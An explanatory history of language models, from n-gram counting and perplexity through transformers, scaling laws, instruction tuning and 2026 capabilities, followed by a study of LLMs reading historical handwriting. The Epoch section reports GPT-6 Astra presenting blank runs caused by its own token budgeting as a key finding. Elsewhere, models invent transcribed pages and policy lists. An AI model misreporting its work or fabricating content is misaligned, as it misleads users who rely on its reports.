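The speech recognizers of the 1980s combined a model of sounds with a language model, which estimated how probable a string of words was. Large language models (LLMs) developed from these earlier language models. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University each built language models into speech recognizers in the mid-1970s, and the IBM group coined the term. When the sounds matched more than one string of words, recognizers used the language model to choose between them. Tesseract did something similar but cruder for print by favoring dictionary words.

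### Counting words

The language models in these recognizers were n-gram models, which predict each word from the one or more words just before it. The probabilities come from counting. Here is a very small training text:

- the cat sat
- the cat ran
- the dog sat

A bigram model predicts each word from only the previous one. "The" occurs three times, followed twice by "cat" and once by "dog", so after "the" the model gives "cat" a probability of 2/3 and "dog" 1/3. After "cat", "sat" and "ran" each have a probability of 1/2. Every sentence starts with "the", so the probability of "the cat sat" is 1 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. A trigram model does the same with the previous two words.

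*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) applies the method to 9,332 questions that people asked a restaurant guide in Berkeley. "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 33%. "Want chinese" occurs six times and "want english" once, so the counts reflect food preferences in Berkeley as well as grammar.

Most sensible word sequences never occur in the training text. In the small example, "ran" never follows "dog", so "the dog ran" has a probability of zero. Longer contexts leave even more sequences unseen. The 20,000-word vocabulary of IBM's Tangora can form 8 trillion different trigrams, far more than anyone could collect.

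Researchers therefore smoothed the counts, moving some probability from sequences they had seen to sequences they had not. The simplest way is to add 1 to every count. In the example, any of the five words or the end of the sentence could follow "dog", so "sat" now has a probability of 2/7 and each of the other five possibilities has 1/7. "The dog ran" no longer has a probability of zero, but "the dog the" is now just as probable. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* compared more refined methods and found that the best choice depended on the amount of training text and the length of the n-grams.

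The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that statistics of this kind could not explain grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, and the same words in reverse order are not. Neither sequence had occurred before, so Chomsky expected any statistical model to treat them alike. In 2000 Fernando Pereira tested this with a bigram model that grouped words into classes by their neighbours. It gave the grammatical version about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

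### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a test text that played no part in its training. For a text of *N* words,

perplexity = (1/*p*<sub>1</sub> × 1/*p*<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/*p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came first, and so on. Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The inverses multiply to 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

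On 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word as well cut this to 170, and using the previous two cut it to 109. A lower perplexity usually means fewer errors in a speech recognizer, though *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* mentions exceptions.

Perplexity has stayed in use longer than n-grams. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested using it to track and pace AI development.

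### Words as lists of numbers

An n-gram model stores "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols, so training examples of one don't improve its predictions for the other. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave each word a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the neural network. The network looks up the vectors of the last few words, passes them through a hidden layer, and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

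In the three-sentence example, "cat" and "dog" both follow "the" and come before "sat". Training therefore tends to give them similar vectors. Similar inputs produce similar outputs, so "ran" also becomes more likely after "dog". The probability of "the" after "dog" rises much less, because "the" never follows an animal in the example.

Bengio and colleagues compared their network with the best n-gram models on two bodies of text:

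| Test text | Training words | Best n-gram model, perplexity | Neural network averaged with trigrams, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus, mixed English | 800,000 | 312 | 252 |
| Associated Press news | 14 million | 117 | 109 |

The network also made better use of context. On the Brown corpus, looking back four words instead of two noticeably improved its predictions but hardly changed those of the n-gram models.

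The gain took a lot of computation. The neural network trained on news text had about 12 million weights, and five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors. Nearly all of the arithmetic (99.7%) went into the output layer, which had to score 17,964 words for every prediction. An n-gram model only had to look up a few counts, and in 2006 Google released counts of five-word sequences from a trillion words of web text, about 70,000 times as much text as Bengio's group had used.

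In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google reduced the computation needed to learn word vectors by removing the middle layer and simplifying the prediction task. Their program, word2vec, learned from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The differences between vectors often matched relationships between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", if the three starting words were excluded. But each word still had only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a lender.

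### Networks with a memory

Bengio's network took a fixed number of words as input. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory, which it updates at each word. The memory can in principle carry information across any distance, but early recurrent networks lost it quickly, for the same reason that deep networks were hard to train before AlexNet. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by a slope at each step back. If each slope is 0.8, a correction that travels back 50 words shrinks by a factor of about 70,000.

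Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a 1991 thesis in Munich. Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, then designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which they published in full in 1997. It updates its memory by addition:

new memory = (keep gate × old memory) + (write gate × new content)

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each word. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the network can record at "keys" that the subject is plural, then set the keep gate to 1 and the write gate to 0 until it has to predict the verb. The memory then passes through unchanged, and so does the correction sent back during training. Shortcuts in residual networks later did the same across layers.

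Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, writes that computing also had to become 1,000 times cheaper before the LSTM could take over translation. By 2016 and 2017, Google and Facebook both translated with a pair of LSTMs, one to read the original sentence and one to write the translation, and Facebook's system handled over 30 billion translations a week.

LSTMs still had two weaknesses. The early translation systems squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed-size memory and did badly on long sentences. Also, because each update to the memory needs the result of the previous one, a graphics processor could not work on all the words of a training text at the same time.

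### Attention and the transformer

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio dealt with the first weakness by letting the translating network draw on every word of the original sentence, with weights that changed for each word it produced. They called this attention. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the recurrent part. Their network, the transformer, passes information between words only through attention.

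Take the phrase "the river bank", and suppose that a word vector has just two numbers, one for water and one for money. "Bank" starts out with half of each. The transformer calculates three lists of numbers for every word: a query, which describes the information that would be useful to that word; a key, which describes the information it can offer; and a value, which is the information itself. To update "bank", it multiplies the query of "bank" by each key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score. If the query is (1, 1), the calculation is:

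| Word | Key | Score | e<sup>score</sup> | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The weights are the exponentials divided by their sum, 11.11, so they add up to 1. The new vector for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values, about (0.79, 0.12), which is nearly all water. In "the savings bank" the same calculation could make it nearly all money. In matrix form, for all words at once,

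attention = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> ÷ √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, softmax is the step that turns scores into weights, and *d* is the length of a key. Dividing by √*d*, which the example leaves out, stops long keys from producing extreme scores.

A transformer runs many attention calculations side by side and stacks them in layers, with ordinary layers of units in between. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention calculations in each. Attention does not account for word order, so the network adds information about position to each word's vector. In a language model, the attention calculation for each word uses only that word and earlier ones, because otherwise the network could copy the word it has to predict.

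In a transformer, information travels between any two words in one step, and the computer can process a whole training text in parallel. On English-to-German translation, the transformer beat the best earlier systems with about an eighth of the training compute of a leading Google system built on LSTMs. The drawback is that the number of word pairs grows with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 words to about 50 million for 10,000 words.

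Schmidhuber traces the transformer to his own 1991 network, which also used one set of learned numbers to weight another. It lacked the transformer's softmax step, and nobody trained a large language model with it at the time.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

Training a model to predict the next word requires no human labels, because the text already contains the right answer. ImageNet's organizers had to pay thousands of people to label photographs, but any page on the web can be training material for a language model. OpenAI used this approach in a series of models called GPT, for generative pre-trained transformer. Like other LLMs, they work with tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is enough to spell any word.

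| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 7,000 unpublished books | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | roughly 10<sup>21</sup> |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | unpublished | unpublished | roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

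The GPT-2 and GPT-4 compute figures are outside estimates. The GPT-3 figure assumes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is about 670,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet, and more than 60 million times the compute used for Bengio's news network, as estimated by the same rule.

OpenAI first trained GPT-1 on plain text, then adjusted it on labelled examples of each task, much as Girshick's group had reused ImageNet features. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. GPT-2 could do some tasks without adjustment. With GPT-3, a user could put a few examples of a task into the prompt, the text that the model continues, and the model would often follow the pattern with its weights unchanged. When the prompt included worked sums, GPT-3 got essentially all two-digit additions right, about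 80% of three-digit ones and 25% of four-digit ones.

Perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small set of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, spans most of this history:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Smoothed 5-grams | 141 |
| Simple recurrent network, about 2011 | 125 |
| LSTM, 2014 | 78 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 36 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 20.5 |

The first three models were trained only on the benchmark's training text, which has under a million words. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on vastly more text, none of it from the benchmark, so the last two improvements came as much from data and model size as from the transformer.

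GPT-4 also accepted images, which soon made language models useful for reading handwriting. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86%, up from 44% for GPT-3. Guessing would be expected to score 25%.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had reason to expect that larger models would work better. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there published formulas for how a language model's error falls as it grows. They measured the error as loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4 per token. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text,

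loss = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> ÷ *N*)<sup>0.076</sup> when data is plentiful

loss = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> ÷ *D*)<sup>0.095</sup> when the model is large enough

Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by 16%, and ten times as much data cut it by 20%. Because the exponents are small, each further improvement requires many times more parameters or data than the last, but the trend held over several orders of magnitude. Kaplan's group advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

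That advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, trained over 400 models and fitted a single formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 ÷ *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model or dataset, because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann's group concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two.

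To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the compute of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it nearly five times as much text. The formula shows where the improvement comes from:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
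| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total predicted loss, including 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The smaller model scored about 67% on MMLU, compared with 60% for Gopher, and was also cheaper to run. Hoffmann's group blamed the earlier mistake on how Kaplan's group scheduled the size of the weight corrections during training. Later studies traced much of it to Kaplan's group running small experiments and leaving some weights out of the parameter count. The 2022 formula was also flawed. When researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, refitted it in 2024, they got noticeably different constants, though the results still supported the advice of about 20 tokens per parameter.

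### Following instructions

A model trained only to predict text, called a base model, is awkward to use. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

In early 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in three stages. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network learned to give each answer a score that matched the rankings:

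probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>score of B − score of A</sup>)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers, and training changed its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which trains a program on the results of its own attempts rather than on examples to copy.

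The contractors preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute that GPT-3 had needed, so GPT-3 must already have had most of the new model's abilities. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way.

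### Training on problems with checkable answers

Human rankings of answers are unreliable for hard problems because a wrong answer can look convincing. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer instead.

Letting the model write out its working also helps. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a problem that takes many steps needs many tokens. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions into the prompt of a model with 540 billion parameters, and its score on school word problems rose from 18% to 57%.

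OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned to write long step-by-step solutions through reinforcement learning. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad team, compared with 12% for OpenAI's standard model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a model this way. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one of four attempts is right, the average score is 0.25. The right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so training makes every token of the right attempt more likely and the tokens of the others slightly less likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. During this training, DeepSeek's model improved from 16% to 71% on the same exam, and its solutions grew longer as it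 rechecked earlier steps more often.

### What the models could do in late 2026

By the end of 2026, language models had solved famous open problems. On December 2, Anthropic published a proof by its language model, Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that an operation never moves anything out of. For example, a rotation of ordinary space keeps every point of its axis on the axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operation on a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace apart from the trivial cases. Claude constructed an operation that has none, as the limit of operations on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces.

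According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), Claude read an OpenAI draft about a weaker version of the invariant subspace problem on November 5 and produced the proof on November 14. The five-page paper comes with a formal version that a computer can check step by step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original question.

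In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The proof shows that for many problems the standard approximate methods are the best possible. For example, suppose you want to split a crowd between two rooms to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split would. The proof implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless fast methods exist for a huge class of problems that most experts believe to be hard. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

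Models also work as agents: they run programs, read the results and choose the next step without waiting for a person. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games that ran on the first try. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, taking about 40 minutes per task.

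Paid work is harder for AI agents. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a test that gives agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. People judge whether a client would accept the result. The best agent's success rate has risen from 2.5% when the test was released to 15.8%.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Their failures often came from poor judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though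 it had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow. Epoch had dropped a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants.

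### Whether this is still pattern recognition

A language model is in one sense a classifier, because it assigns its input to a category at every step. GPT-3's categories are the roughly 50,000 tokens that could come next in the text, while AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Both learned by backpropagation from the same kind of error measure. Even reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that base models, given hundreds of attempts, solved at least as many problems as versions trained to reason.

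Some of the mathematics fits this view too. The invariant subspace proof started from an idea in another paper. When Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1939, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes him as saying that there are a great many polynomials to check and that machines are good at checking them.

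But simple steps can add up to a complex calculation, as when a processor plays chess by combining ones and zeros. In some small networks, researchers have been able to work out what the steps calculate together. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. At first it had memorized its training sums and failed on the rest. With more training, it came to represent each number as an angle and to add by combining rotations, so it could calculate the right answer for sums it had never seen rather than rely on their resemblance to earlier examples.

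Blumberg's objection also applies less well to the later results. Searching through polynomials cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about infinitely many cases. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the conjecture's proof. More attempts are also unlikely to explain a long proof, because a base model would almost never get thousands of steps right by luck.

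"Pattern recognition" therefore still accurately describes a single prediction and the way a base model learns, but not an agent that spends hours on a problem, tests its partial results and produces a new proof. Epoch's tests don't justify returning to the older term, because people who reuse old ideas and overrate their own work are still reasoning, even if they do it badly.

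## Language models return to reading handwriting

In 1968 R. S. Morgan, an archaeologist and computer scientist at the University of Manitoba, wrote that many humanities scholars were eagerly waiting for a computer that could scan a book. He had just seen the IBM 1287, a machine from the mid-1960s that read ten digits and five letters if people wrote them in special boxes on cards. Morgan hoped that scholars could soon feed whole texts into "the maw of the machine". The historian Mark Humphries (2025) tells this story in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* to introduce his test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose language model. The model read historical English handwriting about as accurately as professional typists copy typed pages.

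### Why cursive was so hard

The boxes on the IBM cards kept the characters apart, but cursive letters run together. In many hands, an "i" is one short upright stroke, an "n" or "u" is two, and an "m" is three. The word "minimum" is then a row of 15 strokes, which can be divided into groups of one, two or three in 5,768 ways. The dots over the "i"s rule out most of these, but only if the writer put them in the right place. As with speech, a program has to find where each letter ends while identifying it. Old documents also have faded ink, abbreviations, and words squeezed in between the lines.

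Transkribus, the best-known specialized program, first finds the lines of writing on a page and then reads them with a neural network. Users can train a network on a particular person's handwriting by typing out sample pages. According to Humphries, Transkribus gets about 8% of characters and 20% of words wrong on English documents without such training. After training on dozens of sample pages, the rates fall to about 3% of characters and 6 to 8% of words. Typing out the samples makes sense for a thousand pages by the same clerk, but not for a single letter.

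Results vary widely when a model has not been trained on samples of the handwriting it has to read. Transkribus also offers a general model called Text Titan I, with a stated average character error rate of 2.95%. Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, ran it on five public datasets and measured rates of 7 to 41%. NIST saw the same effect in 1992, when programs trained on census workers' digits did badly on students' digits. Text Titan II, trained on more than 250 million words, makes about 47% fewer character errors on average than its predecessor, according to Prokop (2026), in *Introducing Text Titan II*.

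### How a language model reads a page

A language model that accepts images typically cuts a page into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, much like a word vector. It then writes the transcription one token at a time, predicting each token from the image and the text so far. It doesn't need samples of the handwriting or a separate program to find the lines.

In *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, Cohen (2025) compares the two approaches on a letter that the mathematician George Boole wrote to his sister in 1850. Boole wrote that once or twice a week he would "go out to tea". Transkribus read this as "go out letter", while Gemini 3 read it correctly. The shapes on the page may fit "letter" better, but "to tea" is far more probable after "go out". Speech recognizers weighed similar evidence by multiplying a score for the sounds by a score for the words.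 A large language model learns to weigh both kinds of evidence without multiplying separate scores, and it can also use the whole letter and what it has learned about the period.

The same preference for likely words causes errors when the writer wrote something unlikely. An earlier post by Humphries, *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, gives the example of a writer who spells "rug" as "rugg". If "rugg" fits the ink 100 times as well but "rug" is 1,000 times as probable, the model will write "rug". For names, dates and sums of money, context often doesn't help. A letter's wording may not indicate whether it dates from 1762 or 1782, or whether a bill was for 331 or 339 dollars.

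### The test on 50 English documents

Humphries and his colleague Lianne Leddy collected 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, totaling about 10,000 words. They include letters, legal papers, minutes and journals in dozens of hands, from a barely literate scrawl to formal script. The two historians tried to choose documents that were not in the models' training data, but they could not be certain.

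In November 2025 they ran each document through Gemini 3 Pro ten times. Their strict error count includes every difference from the correct text. A looser count excludes differences in punctuation, capitalization, and formatting, as well as text that is ambiguous or illegible.

| Program | Characters wrong, strict | Words wrong, strict | Characters wrong, looser | Words wrong, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
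| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |
| OpenAI's model | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |

The documents average 200 words, so Gemini 3 got about nine words wrong in each by the strict count and fewer than three by the looser one. It made about half as many character errors as Transkribus does after training on samples. It cost about one cent per page.

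As a human benchmark, Humphries cites a study from the 1980s in which experienced typists got 0.95% of characters wrong on average, with a range of 0.4 to 1.9%, and novices got 3.2% wrong. Gemini's strict error rate of 1.67% is near the high end of the experienced typists' range. The typists had an easier task because they were copying typed text, but 68% of human errors in such work come from hitting the wrong key, so their error rates partly reflect typing rather than reading. A careful reader who checked the result against the page would do better than these typists.

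The ten runs show that the result is repeatable, but they add little to the sample of 50 documents, all in one language. Humphries had set the model to choose the most probable token each time, and it transcribed each document almost identically in every run.

Of Gemini's errors, 61% replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a modern spelling or a standard capital, though the model avoided such changes about 99% of the time. Another 6% of the errors were in names and numbers. Humphries found no invented passages, and only 20 errors in 10,040 words such as "these" for "those".

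One case shows how hard it can be to tell a correction from an error. In October 2025 Humphries tried an unreleased Google model, probably an early Gemini 3, on a page from an Albany merchant's daybook of 1758. The clerk had recorded the sale of a loaf of sugar, "145", at 1 shilling and 4 pence, for a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The model wrote the quantity as "14 lb 5 oz". This is correct, as the arithmetic confirms:

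- total price: 19 × 12 + 1 = 229 pence
- price per pound: 12 + 4 = 16 pence
- weight: 229 ÷ 16 = 14.3125 pounds, or 14 pounds 5 ounces

Humphries thinks the model must have worked backwards from the price in something like this way, but it may not have needed to. If "145" stands for pounds and ounces, the only sensible split is 14 and 5, because nobody would write 1 pound 45 ounces. He couldn't repeat the test because the model stopped appearing. The transcription also broke his instructions to copy the text exactly as written.

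### Unexpected words and difficult pages

Models are more prone to substituting likely words in languages and subjects that are rare in the training data. *Mid-C20th Yiddish HTR* describes a test of Gemini 3 on a letter from the 1940s. On the first five lines, which contain a greeting and remarks about health and earlier letters, the character error rate ranged from 0 to 17%. The model made serious errors in the next four lines, which were about a locksmith's workshop. It turned "lathes" into the common verb "receive", a milling machine into a threshing machine, and the start of a word for locksmithing into the greeting "Sholom Aleichem". It did better after the user told it that the letter described a workshop and used Russian technical terms.

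Layout causes a different kind of failure. For *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* (2026), Wang and Yu gave three models five clippings from 1945 Chinese newspapers. The text was printed and the images were clear, but the columns ran from right to left and wrapped around pictures and headlines. Doubao, a Chinese model, often read the columns in reverse order. GPT-5 lost its place in an article about re-educating prisoners and made up a ten-point policy list based on the headline. Gemini 3 followed the columns correctly but changed a phrase about plays on "Japanese bandit atrocities" to "daily meaningful plays". Wang and Yu suspect its safety training made it avoid the original wording. A simpler explanation is that it confused two similar characters and then chose words to fit, as it did with the Yiddish letter.

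Readers of Humphries's post reported problems that his test had not shown. One found that Gemini sometimes skipped whole lines, replaced words, and handled notes in the margins poorly. Another had good results in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese when the writing was clear, and concluded that the difficulty of the handwriting mattered more than the language. Cohen tried a letter in which Jane Austen had saved paper by turning the page sideways and writing across her own lines. Gemini got most of the horizontal text and some phrases of the crossed writing, and indicated where the text was too obscured to read.

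Results also depend heavily on the model. In January 2026, librarians at the University of Virginia tried four chatbots on 15 of their most difficult documents, as Minturn (2026) reports in *Gamechanger*. Nearly every group rated Gemini the best and Microsoft's Copilot the worst. Copilot invented pages and got every name wrong in the daybooks of a nineteenth-century police guard. One librarian, who knew the opening of the Koran by heart, watched ChatGPT transcribe it correctly and wondered how much of the transcription came from the model's training data rather than the page.

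### Tests in other languages

Crosilla and colleagues compared eight language models with Transkribus on seven public datasets. The models date from 2024, well before Gemini 3. These are the character error rates of Transkribus and of the best language model on each set:

| Handwriting | Transkribus | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Modern English | 9.1% | 1.7% |
| Modern French | 10.7% | 1.6% |
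| English, 18th and 19th centuries | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Italian, 18th century | 25.9% | 20.6% |
| Italian, 19th century | 37.2% | 26.4% |
| German, French and Italian, 19th century | 14.4% | 41.2% |
| German, 15th to 19th centuries | 40.6% | 71.2% |

Language models were already excellent at reading modern handwriting, but their transcriptions of old German were useless. Asking them to check their own transcriptions against the image didn't reliably help, and on modern English it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate from 1.8% to 8.6%.

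In a more recent test, *WildHandBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 500 difficult documents, including calligraphy, medical records and handwritten tables. Most were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. The researchers tested 18 models and a group of native Chinese speakers, who read each document once without help.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | People |
|---|---|---|
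| Ordinary text: error rate (lower is better) | 24.3% | 30.1% |
| Tables: score out of 100 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Formulas: score out of 100 | 79.4 | 86.6 |
| Overall score out of 100 | 71.9 | 77.1 |

The model beat people on ordinary text, though Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because its output matched the required format better. Although it is newer than Gemini 3, its error rate was about 15 times the strict rate Gemini 3 achieved on the Humphries and Leddy documents. The measures differ slightly, but most of the gap must be because Zhang and colleagues' documents were harder.

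Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many errors came from expectations about language. For each wrong passage, they used a separate language model to measure how predictable the wrong and correct versions were (their perplexity). If the wrong version was more predictable, they attributed the error to expectations. By this measure, expectations caused 78% of Gemini's errors and 49% of people's. But most of the difference comes from tables and formulas, and the formula figures are inflated because the code for writing formulas is very predictable. On ordinary text the shares were 71% and 67%, so people also tend to replace unclear words with more likely ones.

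People and models differed more clearly when they could not read something. A person transcribing one doctor's note put question marks in place of most of the diagnosis. Gemini gave a plausible diagnosis that was wrong on two of three points, and named two drugs where the doctor had written only to continue the medication. In another document, someone had copied a famous poem by Su Shi with two characters in an unusual order. Gemini restored the standard order, probably from memory.

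Models can also err in the opposite direction. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) mentions a test in which language models "over-historicised" eighteenth-century Russian texts, making them look more archaic than they were.

### Seeing and reasoning

Longer reasoning helps models a lot in mathematics but does little for reading. Humphries got the best transcriptions with the models' reasoning set to the minimum. He saw the same pattern with a trick picture of a clock. Gemini nearly always gave the right time with little reasoning, but with more it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

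Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a broader test, *Humanity's First Exam*. They built its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong. One asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when models had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

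The 73% shows that seeing remains a weak point in models that can prove difficult theorems. It doesn't mean that most mistakes in everyday use are visual, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. The result supports the reader who blamed difficult handwriting more than unfamiliar languages. The Yiddish letter shows that vocabulary matters too, since the same writer's handwriting became much harder for the model to read when the subject changed.

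### How far the task is solved

For a historian who wants to search or read English letters in a reasonably clear hand, the problem is largely solved. Publishing an authoritative edition is more demanding. An editor of the letters of the US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore writes in *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) that Gemini 3 read nearly every word of a page by a politician with horrendous handwriting. But in a letter about presidents rejecting bills, it misread "Vetos" as "Votes". Such an error is easy to miss because the sentence still reads well, whereas a misreading like "go out letter" is obviously wrong. The edition's staff will use the model only for first drafts and still check each transcription several times.

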